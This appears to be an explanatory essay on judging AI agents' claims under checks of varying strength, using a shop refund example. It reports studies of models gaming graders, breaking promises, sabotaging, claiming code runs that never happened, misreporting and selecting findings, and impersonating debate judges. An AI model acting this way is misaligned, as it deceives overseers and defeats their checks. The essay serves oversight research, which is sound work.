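A model that does well on many different checks may have learned to do careful work, or it may have learned to work out what each check rewards. As long as the checks reward good work, both lead to the same behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and measuring whether its behavior changed accordingly.

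Researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies write in the style their grader supposedly prefers, the model is following the grader and not the user. Stating the preferences in the prompt would work less well, because a capable model might recognize the test.

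The researchers applied this method to models from four stages of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. None had received safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less. The trend was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

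Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

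| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version gave both the least honest and the most honest results of the four cases, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. Its rate of 87% was close to what it had been before it read any of the documents. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator.

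This is the strongest evidence for the sceptical reading, because the late model's honesty depended on whether it believed honesty was being rewarded. When nobody can check a claim, as with the shop's sales, such a model either has no grader to satisfy or may try to satisfy one that rewards whatever sounds convincing. The result doesn't describe o3 as released, since later training may have changed this behavior. But Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behavior may only teach a model more about what is rewarded, without changing its underlying preferences.

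The models sometimes wrote openly about their graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call reasoning about oversight from outside a scenario "metagaming". According to OpenAI, it had become so elaborate in some scenarios by the end of this training that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being tested. It seems rare in ordinary use. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* puts confirmed cases at about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in one sample. But a model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that reads activations and found signs of this in about 5% of the training episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8.

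### What cheating on code can spread to

Training that teaches a model to cheat seems to increase its attention to the grader. Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When the documents reversed the grader's preference, the coding style of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted to match by an average of 33 percentage points before the cheating training and 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

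MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that the damage can go well beyond code. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. The model learned to cheat, and also began to attempt sabotage and cooperate with malicious users, which the training had never rewarded. Either preventing the cheating or making the safety training more varied prevented these other behaviors.

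A third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. The model may still learn the cheat, but using it no longer means disobeying instructions, so training is less likely to teach disobedience in general. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can still have undesirable side effects. The success of such a small change in wording suggests that what the model generalizes from training depends on how it interprets the rewarded behavior, not only on whether a checker accepted it.

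### Claims about work that never happened

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't depend on whether the model describes its work accurately. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run Python code in conversations where it had no tool to run it. In one case it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested reinforcement learning on final answers as one possible cause, but outsiders can't confirm this without access to the training.

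Nobody was checking these claims about tool use, but someone could have found them false by comparing them with the system's logs. Developers can therefore train directly against invented tool use.

Later models still misreport their work in other ways. Some, for example, didn't admit to cheating on the UK AI Security Institute's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a milder case, in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other AI models. Astra set the limit on the models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The runs were real this time, but the conclusion was wrong, and a log showing only which programs had run would not have revealed the mistake.

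### Benchmark scores and work graded by hand

Astra's experiment was one of 11 tasks that Epoch AI drew from its own work. Others included designing graphics and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that a manager would have rejected or sent back all of this work, so the score does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

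Epoch AI repeated the comparison in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two models can therefore do about equally well on work a program can grade and still differ a lot on work a person has to grade.

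The comparison measures quality rather than honesty, and it covers only a few tasks at one organization. Its most relevant finding for uncheckable claims is that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This matters because, without a checker, a model has to rely on its own judgement of whether an answer is good enough.

### How to tell the two readings apart

The evidence lacks a controlled comparison of models that differ only in their training on checkable tasks. Researchers could make three copies of a model that has had no honesty training and give each the same mathematics and coding problems. One would train with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. Another would lose a moderate number of points for wrong answers and none for "I don't know". The third would receive random rewards, to show how much of any change comes from extra training of any kind.

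All three models would then answer questions from outside mathematics and code, such as what an unpublished survey found or why a shop lost customers. The researchers would choose cases where they had reliable evidence that had never appeared in any text. To separate lies from honest mistakes, they would follow the MASK benchmark and ask each model for its view in a neutral setting, then again when a confident answer would please the user. They would also use invented documents to convince half the copies of each model that someone always audits such answers, and the other half that nobody ever does.

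If careful habits carry over, the models trained with real checks should make fewer unsupported claims than the lottery model, whether or not they expect an audit. If they have mainly learned to please a grader, the improvement should shrink or disappear when they don't expect an audit. If only the model that lost points for wrong answers improves, that would mean honesty depends more on how developers score the checkable tasks than on their being checkable.

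## How overseers should treat checked and unchecked claims

Nobody has run that comparison yet, so an overseer can't assume that a model trained on checkable tasks will be honest about everything else. The overseer has to judge each claim by the evidence behind it.

Suppose a shop's website sometimes charges customers twice for one order. The owner asks a coding agent to fix this and to design a service in which an AI model refunds anyone charged twice. The agent reports that the tests pass, the bug is fixed and the refund design is safe. It sounds equally sure of all three claims, but the evidence for them differs a lot.

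### Five questions about a check

To find out how much support a check gives a grounded claim, the overseer can ask five questions, of which the four questions for Lean proofs are a specialized version. The answers for the shop might look like this:

| | "The tests pass" | "The bug is fixed" | "The design is safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly did the check cover? | The inputs in the test suite | One order sent twice | A few sample refund requests |
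| Who ran it? | The agent | The agent, using its own test | A second model from the same developer |
| Could the agent influence it? | Yes, if it can edit the tests | Yes, by choosing an easy test | Yes, by choosing the requests |
| How many attempts did it take? | The log shows this | The log shows this | Nobody recorded it |
| Would a false claim have failed? | Yes, on a clean copy | Only if the test reproduces the fault | Probably not |

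The owner can settle the first claim by running the original tests on a clean copy of the project. For the second claim, the owner should also run the agent's new test on the old code. If the old code passes too, the test can't detect the fault, so its result doesn't support the claim. If the old code fails and the new code passes, the claim is grounded. The owner still needs some tests that the agent didn't choose, because most failed bug fixes in the study by Lin and colleagues had passed the agent's own checks.

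The third claim covers every future customer, including those who try to trick the refund model. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, warns that if the proposer and the reviewer share a mistake, neither would catch it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could also miss dangerous abilities.

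The owner may get further by adding an ordinary program, which the refund model can't edit, to reject any refund larger than the recorded overpayment and any second refund for the same order. Programmers could test or even prove that this program works, and the shop's losses would then be limited whatever the model did. The program wouldn't check whether the model treats customers fairly.

### What a second check adds

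Suppose the overseer starts at even odds and uses checks that pass 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. By the odds formula, one pass raises the probability that the claim is true to 95%. If a second check makes its errors independently, another pass multiplies the odds by 19 again:

$$1 \times 19 \times 19 = 361, \quad \text{a probability of about } 99.7\%$$

If the second check misses exactly the same false claims as the first, passing it adds no evidence, and the probability stays at 95%.

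Most pairs of checks fall between these cases. The value of the second check depends on how often it passes false claims that were wrongly passed by the first. If that rate is 50%, a second pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 0.95/0.50 = 1.9, and the probability rises to about 97%.

AI reviewers share many blind spots. A standard formula converts $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

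$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A second model from the agent's own developer is therefore a poor choice of reviewer for the refund design.

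Agreement between models can't show how much error they share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) estimates a minimum for shared error without an answer key by counting the contradictions that models have in common. But this count misses any mistake that the models all make consistently, because it produces no contradiction.

Adding checks also makes an overseer reject more true claims. An overseer who requires five independent passes will almost never accept a false claim, but will reject 23% of true ones, because each has five chances to fail. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person with limited time can keep both errors low. In their example, an organizer checks an AI-made conference schedule by picking requirements at random and comparing them with fixed records. If a tenth of the requirements are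 broken, 30 random checks will miss the problem only about 4% of the time, however persuasive the model is. Their guarantee depends on knowing such rates in advance, and they tested the method only with AI models as reviewers.

### How retries weaken a pass

Zhang and colleagues reject a claim at its first failed check. Many coding agents do the opposite and try again until something passes. Suppose a false claim can be retried up to 20 times, the check's errors are independent, and the overseer hears only about a pass. The chance that the false claim gets through is

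$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A true claim is almost certain to pass at least once, so the reported pass multiplies the odds that the claim is true by only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. The probability that it is true is then about 61%.

A complete log would change the conclusion. If it showed two failures and then a pass on an unchanged program, the failures would divide the odds by 19 twice and the pass would multiply them by 19 once, leaving the claim with about a 5% chance of being true. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends recording every run of a check. It allows retries for infrastructure faults such as a timeout, provided the record shows that the program and the check stayed the same.

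The 64% figure is too pessimistic for many checks. A test without randomness gives the same program the same result every time, so repeating it adds no risk. A checker's errors can also be correlated across different answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that eight answers by a small model to the same problem carried as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers. Such correlation makes retries less dangerous, though it also makes a second check less useful.

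Retries do more harm when the agent can vary its work. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test would have produced a statistically significant result 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. Picking the best of 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively, would give about the same rates. The request invited such selection, but the agents sometimes claimed that they hadn't selected anything.

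An analysis can look sound on its own, so reading it more carefully may not reveal a problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) suggests comparing the reported result with those of other reasonable analyses of the same data. If the reported result is an outlier, the overseer has a reason to doubt it.

In programming, the risk that a solution passes the tests but is wrong grows with the number of attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that models solve the easy problems within a few tries, and that a passing solution to one of the remaining hard problems is more likely to be wrong. If accepting wrong solutions has serious consequences, further attempts can do more harm than good.

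### Rewarding answers or steps

Developers can also try to make an AI system's work easier to judge, for example by rewarding each step of its reasoning in addition to, or instead of, the final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics. One model learned only from whether its final answers were right, while another learned from people's worked solutions and from labels that marked the first wrong step.

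| | Answers only | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 16.6% | 12.9% |
| Right answers with at least one wrong step | 12.4% | 3.8% |

The raters often disagreed about steps, so the second row is imprecise. In one solution with a correct final answer, the model wrote that there are 2 days in a day. Such mistakes matter to a student who wants to learn the method, and to an overseer who uses the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

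Uesato and colleagues also argue that rewarding steps reduces the incentive to tamper. If a person scores each action when the agent proposes it, the agent gains nothing from manipulating later measurements. But Silver and Sutton would call this human prejudgement, since the person must recognize a good step before seeing its outcome. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) notes that labels are also expensive, because judging a step may require an expert or a formal proof. Developers can instead train a model to score the steps, but *VeriGate* (2026) notes that these models can be biased and open to reward hacking.

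Training on outcomes can teach a model to check steps without step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training models to judge whether a whole piece of work succeeded also made them better at finding the first error, by up to 5.4 percentage points on agent tasks. The gains were larger in mathematics, where a wrong answer usually has a wrong step behind it. But an agent can fail by leaving something out. If the shop's agent never tested two payments arriving at once, every step it did take could still be correct.

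### Debate before a judge

In debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a weaker model or a person judges who is right. Supporters hope that the critic can point out errors the judge would have missed. Debate has worked best when the debaters could quote from evidence that the judge couldn't see, and results have been mixed when everyone had the same information.

The best recent result comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver got a higher reward when the judge accepted its answer, and a critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected it. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text impersonating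 the judge or another participant. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and 77.3%.

The critic can also fool the judge. In early experiments it won nearly every debate by writing at length, until Kenton and colleagues limited its replies to 150 words. A critic facing an especially weak judge invented quotations. The researchers have not yet tested the method on value judgements or other questions without a checkable answer, where they expect it to be harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

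A critic also helps only if the judge uses it well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave most of the benefit.

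*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) found that debate helped people more than it helped weaker AI judges. Debates about unfamiliar technologies raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while advice from a single model didn't help. But each question had two options, so 57.6% is not far above guessing. People are also easily swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Tricks such as jargon and extra length moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

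A critic of the refund design would be most useful if it found a specific attack. For example, it might claim that a customer can collect two refunds by sending both requests in the same second. The owner could then try the attack and wouldn't have to decide which model argued better.

### Training a model to be easy to check

Prover-verifier training rewards a model for solutions that a weaker model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, described a version that repeats two steps:

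1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger prover practices two roles. As a helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As a sneaky prover, it earns reward for wrong ones that do.

As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only to be correct, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

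Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of this loss of accuracy by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to be easier to check while keeping the answer. The pair scored 56.9% on school mathematics, against 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a single model trained in the ordinary prover-verifier game. But the models were small and old, and nobody tested whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. The rewrite also doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. Unlike eliciting latent knowledge, the method doesn't try to discover what the solver knows.

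### Rerunning checks out of the system's reach

The simplest proposal is for the overseer to repeat the check on a separate machine, with tests that the agent couldn't read or change. This prevents the agent from tampering with the check and lets the overseer count the attempts. Lean's comparator works this way.

An outside check can still be wrong. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes an audit that found 28 defects in a test suite for agents that revive old software. Of these, 24 caused the suite to reject good work and two caused it to accept bad work. The researchers had first blamed the model in all but one case. Rerunning the suite elsewhere would have reproduced all of these errors.

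Rerunning gives the strongest evidence for "the tests pass", but much less for "this design is safe", because nobody has a program that tests for safety in general. Debate applies to more kinds of claims, but its verdict depends on a judge who may be fooled. An overseer can also combine the methods by having a critic propose an attack, then running it on a machine that neither model controls.

### Are unchecked claims less accurate?

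In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) make one of the few direct comparisons. Kosmos is an AI system that spends up to 12 hours analyzing a dataset and reading papers, then writes reports on what it found. The researchers asked scientists to test 102 statements from three reports by redoing the analysis or searching the literature themselves, without seeing Kosmos's code or the papers it had cited.

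| Source of the statement | Rated accurate |
|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combined the two | 57.9% |

Statements from the literature depend on what other people wrote, but they were nearly as accurate as those from data analysis. Overseers should therefore not equally distrust everything a model takes from text.

Kosmos was less accurate when it interpreted results. Mitchener and colleagues think it often confused statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and reviewers noticed that it overstated its claims. The percentages imply that there were only 19 interpretive statements, 11 of them accurate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The developers also ran the evaluation themselves, and the system is a year old. Still, the result is a good reason to look more closely at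 a report's interpretations of its numbers.

An analysis can be reproducible and still be the wrong one to run. The researchers did not assess whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses, and they know of no automated way to judge whether a finding is accurate, new and important.

### Forecasts, values and strategy

Suppose the shop's agent also predicts that automatic refunds will increase sales within five years, and recommends closing the telephone help line to pay for them. No check available today can confirm the forecast, and the advice also depends on how much the owner cares about customers who prefer to talk to a person.

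Such claims deserve skepticism because a model may have learned to say what sounds convincing, and nothing will contradict it for years. Asking more models may add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. They tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so 30 estimates from different models carried about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. These were estimates of existing facts, and some of the shared error may have come from the answer key, but models trained on similar text could easily share mistakes about the future too.

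However, a decision that ignores a forecast still relies on an assumption about the future. A town that refuses to build a flood wall because nobody can verify next century's rainfall is assuming that its present defenses will be enough. An overseer who accepts only measured benefits will also tend to favor plans whose benefits are easy to measure. Within a month of closing the help line, the shop can count the money it has saved, but it may never learn how many customers stopped trusting it.

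The overseer can avoid both mistakes by separating how much to believe a claim from how much attention it deserves. An unchecked forecast may deserve little confidence but a long discussion, because a lot depends on it. The owner could keep a record of the agent's short-term forecasts and check whether events it called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. A good record on next month's sales would be some evidence that its forecasts of next year's sales are reliable, but much weaker evidence for its forecasts about a market that doesn't exist yet. A strategy also often contains claims that the owner can test. For example, the owner could close the help line for one day a week and learn something about the effects before the decision became hard to reverse.

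Values need different treatment. A survey can measure how many customers want a help line, but not how much the shop owes to the few who can't manage without one. A model can offer arguments and point out consequences the owner missed, but the people responsible for the decision should still make it, and their reasons should be open to challenge.

### When the overseer gets tired

All of this depends on the overseer paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities the job requires. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve. People also lose skills they no longer practice, which makes them less able to step in when something unusual happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

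Mitchell and colleagues worry most about developers using these approvals for training. A tired person may approve any fluent plan, so the model learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which makes careful review even less likely. They write that "the human rater can become the exploitable part of the reward channel". This would be ordinary reward hacking with a person as the checker. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility and haven't measured it. Some of their evidence about declining skills comes from personal accounts and early studies.

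One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine user evaluates a page, whereas an agent's overseer must follow a long series of actions as they happen. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because a tired person may not read those either.

One remedy from Mitchell and colleagues is to plant known errors in an agent's work and record how many the overseer catches. This would estimate the overseer's false-pass rate. If an overseer misses 8 of 20 planted errors and approves 95% of good work, then work with a 50% chance of being good before review has only about a 70% chance after approval. The organization could then give the overseer a break or move them to another task. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such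 monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

They also recommend comparing an agent's summary with the raw log and automating checks that need no judgement. At the shop, a program could rerun the tests after every change and alert the owner only when one fails. The owner would then have more time to think about whether the refund design is safe, and could do so before reading the agent's opinion.
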